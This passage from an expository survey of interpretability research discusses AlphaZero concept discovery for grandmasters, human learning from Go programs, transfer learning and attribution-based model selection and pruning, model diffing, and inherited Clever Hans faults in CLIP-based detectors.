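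If the explanation was wrong and the shortlist is no better than a random choice, the share of real features among the survivors falls to about 6%, no worse than testing everything. Artefacts are a greater danger. If 5 of the 50 features are artefacts that also occur in the test data, about 4 of them pass, and only 4 of the 10 survivors are real. Triage therefore works well against unfaithful explanations, but not against artefacts. It is also unclear how good shortlists are in practice, because finding out would require researchers to publish the ones that failed.

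### Results that come with a proof

AI systems now produce finished mathematical results that people can check without knowing how the model found them. Halverson describes FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes programs, a trusted checker scores them, and the system develops the best ones further. The result is a program that anyone can read. By May 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step.

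A proof that Lean accepts is valid whatever the model's activations represent, and it can't be an artefact of data collection. The knot researchers needed attribution in 2021 because their network could output only a predicted signature. A system that writes proofs can output both a relation and its proof.

People may still not understand the result. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, accept that AI can solve major problems. But they argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that the companies' race to solve famous problems harms mathematics.

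People can gain some of that understanding by working through the written argument. Nine mathematicians did so for the Erdős counterexample, which they verified and explained in a short companion paper. An Anthropic model's proof overturned two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, and Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof. Both groups worked from the model's output.

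Medicine has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Pleiades can help diagnose a patient, but it doesn't provide an argument that a doctor could check line by line. A language model asked for such an argument may produce a plausible one that doesn't match what the model computed. Examining a model's internals can still help researchers decide which of several thousand possible markers to test first, but they need blood samples from new patients to confirm one.

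## Teaching people what a stronger model knows

In chess, unlike medicine, people can immediately check an idea against a program that plays far better than any person, so chess is a good place to test whether people can learn something that only a model has learned. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for ideas that human games lack, turned these into puzzles, and gave the puzzles to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

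### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network rates positions and suggests moves, and the search follows the suggestions several moves deep before AlphaZero settles on a line of play. The search record for a position therefore contains the chosen line and others that AlphaZero rejected. Schut and colleagues reasoned that if a plan serves some idea, the idea should be more strongly present along the chosen line. Like the concept directions described earlier, it takes the form of a direction v in one layer, but nobody has to name or label the concept first. A program looks for

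the v with the smallest |v1| + |v2| + … such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the chosen and the rejected line. Keeping the sum small sets most entries of v to zero. Taken literally, the formula would also accept a v made entirely of zeros, so the chosen line has to come out ahead by some margin.

Suppose a layer has three units, the margin is 1, and the activations on the chosen line exceed those on the rejected line by (2, 0, 1) after one move and (2, 1, −1) after two. The answer is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which puts the chosen line ahead by exactly 1 both times. The second and third units have zero weight in v because they don't consistently favour the chosen line.

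Many directions can fit a single pair of lines by accident. The researchers therefore added rejected lines that branch off later in the plan, and ignored pairs in which AlphaZero rated the two lines about equally. When a plan worked by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They also concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one, so these positions probably involve things AlphaZero learned late.

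To choose the layers, they compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857, although the positions were no more varied. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but it doesn't show that the extra is useful. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in another strong chess network. They could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50 to 65%. The deeper layers may hold ideas that people lack, or they may have dropped information that the network no longer needs to pick a move.

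### Filters for teachability and novelty

Many directions found in this way fit only one position or repeat what players already know. Schut and colleagues first filtered them by testing whether another network could learn the concept. This student was an early version of AlphaZero, the latest one whose best move matched the teacher's in fewer than 20% of the test positions. For each direction v, they collected positions where v puts AlphaZero's chosen line ahead, trained the student to copy the teacher's move probabilities on some of them, and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead.

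Training on the concept helped far more than training on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of positions illustrating the concept, the student played such positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. It also improved more on random positions than the student trained on them did, so part of what it learned was not specific to the concept. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

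The second filter asks whether the concept is new to people. A program finds the main directions in which activations vary across human games, and does the same for AlphaZero's games. It then rebuilds v as closely as possible from k directions of each kind:

novelty = squared error using human directions − squared error using AlphaZero's directions

For example, if v = (3, 4) and k = 1, with (1, 0) as the human direction and (0.6, 0.8) as AlphaZero's, the closest match along the human direction is (3, 0), which leaves a squared error of 16. AlphaZero's direction reconstructs v exactly, so the novelty is 16. A concept passed only if its novelty was positive for every k tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

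The novelty score measures only what appears in human games, so an idea that every grandmaster understands but seldom gets to use could pass as new. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective, since a new concept may just combine familiar ones in a new way.

### The grandmasters' results

Each grandmaster was assigned a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they tried to solve puzzles unaided. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and in the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or third phase. The players were not told which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

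| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players called the ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural" and "very complicated". In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to that same square. A few moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better after this sacrifice because Black's pawn has moved, and would otherwise be lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

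All four players improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to get better or worse. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But with that average and that mix of rises, ties and falls, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The gain is still unlikely to be pure luck at 0.32, but the true average could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles.

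### Concepts or habits

Even a real gain might only mean that, after seeing a dozen solutions, a player has learned to distrust the obvious move and look for a quiet, strange one. Schut and colleagues call this possibility priming and say its extent is unclear. They argue that world-class players are harder to prime than weaker players because they already look for non-obvious ideas.

This is only partly convincing. The grandmasters had found AlphaZero's move in just a quarter of the first puzzles using their usual search, so a general hint could still have helped them a lot. The player who had solved none gained the most. The researchers also find it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept have in common, and the players had to work that out from four unlabelled examples. A rule such as "consider giving up material for a long-term advantage" would have been easier to learn and might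 have helped with several concepts at once.

Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters had no comparison group. Even with only four players, the study could have included a control by showing each player AlphaZero's solutions for two concepts, then testing them on new puzzles for those two and for the others. Equal gains on both would suggest that the players had picked up a general habit, while larger gains on the taught concepts would suggest that they had learned the concepts themselves. The study also had no later test, so nobody knows whether the players kept what they had learned.

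Schut and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study. Orgad and colleagues rate it more highly, counting it among the interpretability results with both a precise use and demonstrated value. The use is precise, but an experiment with four players and no control is weak evidence of its value.

### Learning from moves alone

The grandmasters saw only positions and moves. Researchers used AlphaZero's activations only to group the positions. To find out what looking inside AlphaZero added, they would have to compare these puzzles with ones chosen by a simpler method, such as picking positions where the two versions of AlphaZero disagree. The random positions used with the students were a weaker comparison.

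Other experiments show that people can learn a good deal from a machine's moves alone. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) paid 1,155 people to collect points by making ten moves through a network of links. Players who always took the largest immediate reward could earn up to 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points first, which opened up links worth 400 points each and raised the maximum total to 2,650. Of 600 people in groups without machines, only one discovered this strategy. A small learning program found it in under five minutes, after practising on 1,000 networks.

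Fifteen other groups each began with five people and three copies of the program. Four generations of eight people followed, and each person chose a member of the previous generation to watch and copy. They could see the candidates' scores but not which candidates were machines. In nine of the 15 groups, at least one person in each of these four generations used the machines' strategy, although only the first of the four could watch the machines directly. In each generation, about 30 to 50% of the players described the strategy in their own words. Every network was new, so the players could not have memorised the moves.

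Unlike the chess study, this experiment has a control group, and it shows that a strategy can last in a population. Each person took part for about 14 minutes, so it doesn't show that individuals remember the strategy. The lead over the all-human groups also shrank, from 405 points in the first generation after the machines to 229 in the fourth. And the strategy fits in one sentence, unlike AlphaZero's concepts. In pilot experiments, people found simpler strategies without help and could not learn ones that needed long, exact sequences of moves. Sorting examples by their activations might help most with ideas of intermediate difficulty, which a learner needs several related cases to understand, but none of these studies tested that.

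*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to rate 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, covering only the first 60 moves of each game. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Before the match, moves that departed from earlier games were 0.61 points worse than other moves on the paper's quality index, but afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse.

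Memorising the machines' openings probably accounts for some of the players' improvement, but not all of it. Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice, and after move 20, when almost every game is already unlike any earlier one. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied 749,190 moves and found that the gains were largest early in the game and that players' moves agreed more closely with the program's suggestions, which suggests some memorising.

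The change in style has lasted. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depend on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This entanglement peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has since stayed above its old level. However, it began to rise around 2008, when programs much weaker than AlphaGo were appearing, so AlphaGo can't be the whole cause. More entanglement doesn't necessarily mean better play, because random moves produce even more of it for most of the game. Professionals still make more mistakes as fights accumulate. And since they continue to train with programs, we can't tell from their games how much they would retain without them.

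### Seeing the reasoning as well

Go also lets us roughly compare the effect of seeing a machine's moves with that of seeing some of the reasoning behind them. AlphaGo's games showed only its moves. From October 2017, free programs such as Leela Zero also showed the estimated chance of winning and the planned reply to any alternative move. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, calculating how much each reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's best move. Players did not improve meaningfully while they had only AlphaGo's moves to study, but they did after the free programs appeared.

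Shin and colleagues conclude that people need to see a machine's reasoning to learn from it. The timing fits this conclusion, but the free programs also let players analyse their own games as often as they liked, and by then everyone had had another 19 months to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. Brinkmann's participants learned without seeing any reasoning, though their task was much easier. The Go players saw the programs' evaluations and planned lines, which were much like the continuations in the grandmasters' second phase. They did not see the programs' activations.

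Models can also teach people by explaining their choices in words. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that people may learn faster now that models can justify surprising moves in English. A justification may not reflect why the model chose the move, but it is still useful if the learner then does better on new problems. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) trained people on electrical circuits with either no explanations, explanations from a language model, or short explanations by experts, then tested them on two related subjects. It concluded that the language model's explanations were not yet sufficient, though this may not hold for today's stronger models.

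Whether explanations help may depend on whether people can check them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies in which people worked with an AI on tasks such as classifying images or predicting house prices. They compared each pair with the better of the person or the AI working alone. The pairs did worse by 0.31 standard deviations when people saw explanations but never learned the right answers, and better by 0.30 when people got both, though the uncertainty interval for the second result includes zero.

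None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those tasks may explain the difference. They also measured how people performed while using the AI, not what they could do afterwards without it. Still, the pattern fits the chess study, where the grandmasters saw AlphaZero's answer to every practice puzzle. In medicine, the right answer may not be known for months, and a doctor who learns a pattern from a model before then could be learning the model's mistakes.

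## Choosing and adapting a model for a new task

Transfer learning uses a model trained on one task or dataset as the starting point for another. A developer can copy the model's parameters in seconds, whereas people learn from a model slowly and only in part. Developers usually don't examine the patterns they transfer, so explanations are worth the effort only if they help people choose, trim or adapt a model better than trial and error would.

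### Splitting a model in two

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains the procedure with handwriting. Suppose a network has learned to recognise the 26 letters of the English alphabet. All its layers except the last act as a feature extractor, which turns an image x into a list of activations φ(x). The last layer holds a list of weights u(i) for each letter i and computes probabilities:

p(i) = exp(u(i) · φ(x)) / (the sum of exp(u(j) · φ(x)) over all letters j)

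If there were only two possible letters, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), an image with activations (2, 1) would give them scores of 2 and 1, and probabilities of 73% and 27%. German letters have much the same strokes and curves as English ones, so the extractor will probably work for German too. A developer replaces the last layer with one that has an output for each German letter, then trains the new layer on labelled German examples.

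The developer also has to decide whether to freeze or fine-tune the extractor. Freezing keeps its parameters fixed while the new last layer trains, whereas fine-tuning uses them as starting values and trains them further. The choice can differ from layer to layer, and *Bridging the Gap Between Simulated and Real Network Data Using Transfer Learning* (2025) adds the option of starting some layers from random numbers if the old model's parameters for those layers aren't useful.

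*Bio-inspired fine-tuning for selective transfer learning in image classification* (2026) points out that freezing the extractor takes little compute and lets several tasks share it. Freezing also makes overfitting much less likely when a hospital has only a few hundred labelled films, because ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters but a new last layer for two classes has only 1,026. But a frozen extractor can't supply a feature it never learned. Fine-tuning can add one if there is enough data.

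Transfer helps most when the new task has few labelled examples, but it can also hurt. Fine-tuning may damage the model's performance on its old task (catastrophic forgetting), which matters only if someone still needs that task. The new model may also turn out worse than one trained from scratch (negative transfer). Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) report a possible case of negative transfer in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*. They fine-tuned a dozen pretrained networks for each of eight collections of medical images. On three sets of abdominal CT images, published networks of the same design trained only on those images did better than every fine-tuned one. The differences were tiny and the training set-ups were not identical, so this is weak evidence of harm, but pretraining clearly brought no great benefit there.

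### What carries over

Jason Yosinski and others ran the classic experiment on transferring layers in 2014. They divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on one half. They then copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half. The first two layers transferred with almost no loss of accuracy. Copying more layers lowered accuracy, partly because the later ones had specialised in the old classes. Neighbouring layers had also adapted to each other, so separating them lowered accuracy somewhat even when the remaining layers were retrained on the original classes. Fine-tuning the copied layers instead of freezing them removed the loss and gave slightly better results than training from scratch. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) still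 describes general features in the lower layers and specialised ones higher up.

In 2020 Behnam Neyshabur and others tested whether the benefit of pretraining comes from reusing features. They cut the new task's images into blocks and shuffled them, which destroys large shapes but preserves simple statistics such as the typical brightness and contrast. A pretrained network still had an advantage over one trained from random numbers. So part of the benefit comes from having adjusted to the general statistics of images rather than from any pattern a person could name. This weakens the earlier argument that successful reuse is a sign that networks have learned general and reliable patterns.

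More recent work suggests that the amount of reuse depends on how different the new data are. *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026) studied models that outline organs and tumours on medical scans. It compared each layer before and after fine-tuning using CKA, a measure that is 1 if the layer still arranges a set of inputs in the same way. For CT scans, with one pretraining method, the early and middle layers changed little and those near the end changed a lot, as Yosinski's results would suggest. For MRI scans, every layer of every model changed a lot. A large change doesn't prove that pretraining was useless, because the pretrained parameters can be a good starting point even if fine-tuning changes them substantially.

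*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that an ordinary pretrained language model already knows how to reason, and that the training that makes it reason at length before answering teaches it when to do so. The paper builds the difference between the pretrained and reasoning models out of interpretable parts, adds these to the pretrained model, and measures how much of the reasoning model's performance they recover. High recovery would mean that the parts are enough to produce the improvement, but, as with circuits, it would not prove that the reasoning model improved in the same way.

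### Comparing attribution maps to choose a source

A developer can often choose among many pretrained models, and fine-tuning all of them may be too expensive. Song, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Model Transferability from Attribution Maps*, proposed choosing by heatmap, on the assumption that models which look at the same parts of an image have learned related features. A program gives about 1,000 unlabelled images to every model and computes an attribution map for each image. The distance between two models is

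d = N / (the sum of the cosine similarities of their maps over all N images)

The distance between two models is the number of images divided by the sum of the similarities between the models' maps for each image. It is 1 if all the maps match. With two images and similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, it is 2/1.6, or 1.25. The developer starts from the model closest to one that already does the new task.

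Song and colleagues tested this on 20 models from Taskonomy, an earlier project that measured how well models for different visual tasks transfer to each other by training all the combinations. They counted a recommendation as correct if it was among Taskonomy's five best sources for the task. With relevance propagation, about 85% of the top three recommendations were correct, compared with the 26% expected from choosing randomly among the 19 other models. The comparison took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, while Taskonomy took thousands of hours.

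The result is good, but it may not be due to the explanations. SVCCA, a method that compares the models' activations directly without attributing anything to the input, also worked well. The best attribution methods matched or slightly beat it and ran faster. No one needed to understand the attribution maps, since a program reduced them to a distance between models. The procedure also requires a model for the new task, which is what the developer is trying to build. A rough model trained on a few labels might be enough, but the models in this test were already fully trained.

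The comparison left out an even simpler alternative, a fixed list of generally good sources. Some Taskonomy models transfer well to almost every task. The model for three-dimensional edges had an average rank of 5.4 as a source, and the one for colouring black-and-white photographs had 5.8, whereas a typical model would rank about tenth. A list with such models at the top might have scored well without using any images.

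Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) show in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* that a fixed list of models can predict fine-tuning results better than transfer scores do. Transfer scores estimate how well a source model will do on a new task from how its frozen features relate to the new labels, without any explanation of the model. On the standard benchmark of 11 image networks, they measured how closely each score's ranking matched the real fine-tuning results. A value of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The best score, LogME, averaged 0.57, while a fixed list that mostly put larger networks first averaged 0.91, although it ignored the new task. When Singh and colleagues removed the largest versions of each design to make size less informative, no score predicted the results reliably across datasets.

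Claßen and colleagues found that seven such scores also agreed poorly with real results on medical images. In one test, they drew five random samples of about 27 breast ultrasound images. LogME ranked a network pretrained on blood cells as the best source for four of the samples and as the worst for the fifth.

The actual results were hardly more stable. For breast ultrasound, a network pretrained on colon tissue tied for second place by accuracy but came eleventh of 12 by AUROC. The test set had only 156 images, and the most accurate network classified four more of them correctly than the networks in second place. No method, whether or not it uses explanations, could be expected to predict a ranking that depends on so few images.

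A developer could always start from a model pretrained on ImageNet. In Claßen and colleagues' results, this choice had or tied for the best AUROC on four of the eight tasks and came within 0.01 of the best on three others. On breast ultrasound, it fell 0.037 short. The gap in accuracy was sometimes larger, reaching 8.7 percentage points on one set of CT images. Trying several sources also takes little energy when the dataset is small. Fine-tuning on the breast images used 0.42 kilowatt-hours of electricity, compared with about 66 for the largest dataset. Shortcuts for choosing a source are therefore most useful for large models and datasets, and any new one should have to outperform both a fixed list of sources and a few trial runs.

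### Deciding which parts to keep

A pretrained model usually contains more than a new task needs, and pruning removes the surplus so that the model runs faster and takes up less memory. The simplest rule is to remove the smallest weights. In *Pruning by Explaining* (2021), Seul-Ki Yeom and others used relevance propagation instead. They ran examples of the new task through an image network, added up the relevance of each unit, removed the least relevant units, and repeated. When they retrained the network after pruning, this method did at least as well as pruning based on weights or gradients. It had a clear advantage when the new task had very little data and they did not retrain.

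This is a measurable benefit of attribution. It is plausibly largest when there is too little data to retrain, because retraining can repair the damage from a badly chosen cut. As with Song's method, though, the program uses the relevance scores without anyone having to interpret them.

A low relevance score doesn't show that a unit is dispensable. Suppose doctors in the second region of the X-ray example want to prune their network. The four kinds of patient are equally common there, so h1 contributes 1 to the old score on average and h2 contributes 0.75. Pruning by relevance would remove h2 first. But the doctors need h1 − h2/2 to recover the shadow, and with h1 alone the best possible accuracy falls from 80% to 65%. Pruning by relevance to the new output would still remove h2 first, because its average contribution to h1 − h2/2 is −0.375. A ranking always puts some unit last, even if the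 network needs every unit, so the doctors would have to measure accuracy after each cut.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Accuracy on the new task shows whether fine-tuning worked, but not what else it changed. In *A Visual Analytics Framework for Explaining and Diagnosing Transfer Learning Processes*, Ma, Fan and colleagues (2020) built an interactive tool that displays the original and fine-tuned models side by side. In one example, they fine-tuned a network to recognise office objects in a new set of photographs. The tool showed which classes the two models handled differently, that the fine-tuned model was less accurate on the old photographs, and which neurons responded similarly to both sets. They evaluated the tool through two case studies and interviews with experts, which did not measure whether it helps developers build better models.

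With language models, the simplest method is to compare the two versions' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this, using both versions' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simpler one, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, and a program grouped similar descriptions into hypotheses. The other ran the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were active more often on one version's answers. A third model then judged the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

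| Models compared | What the methods found |
|---|---|
| Qwen, before and after training on risky financial advice | Both found the harmful advice. Only the plain method noticed that answers had shrunk from 496 to 68 tokens on average. |
| Gemma, before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | Neither found the assumption. Both noticed shorter and less detailed answers. |
| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Both found that one version used more tables, which a count confirmed (13.9% of answers against 0.7%). |

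The two methods were about equally accurate, but the autoencoder tended to pick out small details, such as the vertical bars and hyphens used to draw tables, while the plain method described the tables themselves. A developer who wants to know how fine-tuning changed a model's answers therefore has little reason to start with an autoencoder.

But the autoencoder in this study read only the models' answers, not their activations, so the result is not evidence against looking inside the models. The failure on Gemma suggests that looking inside could help, because the assumption about the user hardly ever showed up in answers to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

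Fine-tuning makes such an internal comparison easier. Two networks trained separately may use their units for different things, but a fine-tuned model starts from the original's parameters. An analyst can therefore run the same text through both models and subtract one set of activations from the other. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that this works for models fine-tuned on a narrow subject. Ordinary fine-tuning covers many subjects and may leave fainter or more confusing traces.

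*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the two models give to every possible next token, a method between reading answers and reading activations. If the original model gives "invest" a score of 1.0 in some context and the fine-tuned one gives it 2.5, the difference is 1.5, even if neither model writes the word. Combining these differences over many texts produces a ranked list of the tokens that fine-tuning favoured most. This can reveal a tendency too weak to appear in the answers, without the need to interpret an inner layer. Kempf and colleagues tried a related comparison of token probabilities and found mostly differences in formatting.

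### Carrying an explanation over to another system

People also transfer what they have learned about one AI system to the next. This can save effort or lead them astray. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, tested whether a suitable explanation could encourage the first and prevent the second. They trained neural networks to predict pairs of related quantities, such as a patient's risk of diabetes and of heart disease. They then approximated each network with a simple formula:

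output = average output + the sum of weight × (the patient's value − the average value)

To explain the second system, they showed how each weight changes:

new weight = scale × old weight

The training procedure that sets the scales keeps as many of them as possible at 1, so that people have less to remember. For heart disease, body mass index had about the same weight as for diabetes, and age counted 1.6 times as much. Average blood sugar had an effect 5.1 times smaller and in the opposite direction.

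In the main experiment, 400 people recruited online each worked through 20 cases on a single topic, either health risks or two sizes of particle in polluted air. Everyone saw explanations for the first system. For the second, people saw either no explanation, the first system's weights, a separate explanation or the scaled one. Those who saw the scaled explanation estimated the second system's outputs most accurately and best understood how its weights differed from the first system's.

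Another experiment, with 222 people, covered systems that make the same prediction from different inputs, such as body mass index in one and height and weight in the other. The explanation needed a grid of conversions, and the benefits were less consistent. On the health task, people estimated outputs no better with the grid than with a separate explanation. Some students in preliminary interviews found the grid overwhelming.

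Those interviews also showed that students who had no explanation for the second system tended to apply the first system's weights to it. Suppose each extra point of blood sugar adds 10.2 to the diabetes score. By the scale above, it subtracts 2 from the heart disease score. Someone who reuses the diabetes weight for heart disease will be wrong by 12.2 for every extra point, and will think that blood sugar raises the score when it lowers it.

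The experiments measured how well people predicted the outputs of the simple formulas, not those of the networks. In the health task, the formulas captured only 72 to 74% of the variation in the networks' outputs, so a person could predict the formula well and still misjudge the network. The scaled explanation also repeated the first system's weights next to the new ones, which may account for part of its advantage. The negative weight for blood sugar is medically suspicious, because high blood sugar is a known risk factor for heart disease. It may have arisen because the inputs overlap, like the misleading vaccination weight in Lipton's example. Participants who did well on this task had learned a relation that would be dangerous to believe about patients. Wang and colleagues warn that if one formula contains a spurious relation, their method can pass it on to the other.

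### Whether understanding makes reuse easier

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues claim that understanding a model makes it easier to reuse. In *Generating and leveraging explanations of AI/ML models in materials and manufacturing research*, Braham, Ruddock and Hardin (2025) give the example of a researcher who wants to adapt a model for finding defects in steel to titanium, which is more expensive to test. They suggest explaining the model on both metals and checking that the explanations are consistent. This is a sensible precaution, but the titanium case is hypothetical, so it doesn't show that the check improves the adapted model.

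The experiments on choosing and pruning models are better evidence that attributions can be useful, but they don't support this claim, because programs used the attributions without any need for human understanding. Wang and colleagues did measure human understanding, but their participants predicted the outputs of finished systems and did not adapt a model.

Understanding what a model's features mean should help most when the new task has no labels. In the X-ray example, doctors in the second region can refit the last step only if they know which of their patients are sick. But someone who had worked out that h1 − h2/2 measures the shadow could set the new step by hand and reach the same 80% accuracy without labels. With even a few dozen labelled films, ordinary refitting would probably find much the same rule, and the advantage of understanding would shrink. In a real network with hundreds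 of features in its last inner layer, refitting needs more labels, but working out what the features mean is also much harder.

An experiment could test this directly. Several teams would adapt the same pretrained model with the same handful of labelled examples, and half of them would also receive an explanation of the model's features. Producing explanations takes time and money, so a fair comparison would include teams that spent the same time and money labelling more examples.

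## Faults that pass from a pretrained model to those built on it

A pretrained model's faults can pass to every model built on it, along with its useful patterns. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such faults in widely used image models. These models learn without task labels, so they output no diagnosis or class for an attribution method to explain. They turn each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, which a downstream model uses to make predictions. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore explained why a model gives two images similar representations.

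### Attribution for pairs of images

The similarity of two images is the dot product of their representations. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, devised a method called BiLRP that credits this number to pairs of features, one from each image. A program runs relevance propagation on both images, separately for each unit k of the representation, and combines the results:

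R(i, j) = the sum over all units k of R(i from k) × R(j from k)

where i is a part of the first image and j a part of the second. A pair gets a high score if both parts contribute strongly to the same units.

Suppose the representation consists of h1 and h2 in the X-ray network, and we compare two patients whose films each show a shadow and a tag. Both films produce activations (2, 1), so their similarity is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. In each film, h1 passes 1 to the shadow and 1 to the tag, while h2 passes −1 to the shadow and 2 to the tag.

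| | Shadow in film 2 | Tag in film 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow in film 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Tag in film 1 | −1 | 5 |

The entries add up to the similarity score, 5, as they always do in a network of this kind without constant terms. The match between the two tags accounts for the whole score, because the other three entries cancel. An ordinary heatmap of the first film would show only the row totals, 1 for the shadow and 4 for the tag, not what each was matched with.

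Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a network that counts matching digits in two six-digit sequences, where the correct pairs are known. BiLRP's results were closer to the correct pairs than those of three simpler methods. They also used it to compare layers of an image network for use in recognising faces. The last layer before the classifier matched little more than eyes or a nose, while a middle layer matched more of the face. When classifiers were trained to identify 605 people, the one built on the last layer was 19% accurate and the one built on the middle layer was 62% accurate. A developer with labels could find the better layer by training those classifiers, but BiLRP also provided a possible reason for the difference.

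### A COVID-19 detector that relied on text

PubMedCLIP is CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, trained further on radiology images. Kauffmann and colleagues froze it and trained a linear classifier on its representations to detect COVID-19. To imitate the early pandemic, when positive X-rays were scarce, they combined two collections. One came from a single hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and predates the disease, so all its X-rays are negative. The other, hosted on GitHub, has positive and negative X-rays from many sources.

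| Test films | Balanced accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 140 | 88.6% | 14% |
| 45 from the NIH | 100% | 0% |
| 95 from GitHub | 75.2% | 40% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative films. The 40% is 10 of 25 negative films, so the true rate could plausibly be between 23% and 59%. Even 23% would be a serious problem for a hospital whose films look more like the GitHub collection.

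BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP matched positive films largely by the text printed on them. Heatmaps of the finished detector also highlighted such annotations. The detector treated marks in the upper right corner, which differed between the two collections, as evidence against COVID-19. BIFOLD, the researchers' institute, reports in its announcement *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP, and that *Nature Machine Intelligence* has published the study.

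The training data also contributed to the problem. It had 272 positive and 168 negative films from GitHub, and 2,552 films from the NIH, all negative. Calling every GitHub film positive and every NIH film negative would have given a balanced accuracy of 97% on the training films. Any classifier could therefore score well in training by recognising the source, and PubMedCLIP made the text that reveals the source easy to use. Kauffmann and colleagues did not report results for a detector built without PubMedCLIP, so we can't tell how many of the false positives were inherited from it.

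Anyone who knew where each film came from could have found the uneven accuracy by testing the two collections separately. BiLRP needed neither the sources nor the diagnoses, so it is useful to someone who has received a pretrained model but has not yet chosen a task for it.

### Logos, people and fine detail

CLIP also relied on text in ordinary photographs. Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck, using representations from CLIP, two other models that learn without labels, and a network trained with labels. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner, so the researchers pasted a similar logo into all 400 test photographs.

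| Pretrained model | Accuracy without added logos | Accuracy with added logos |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

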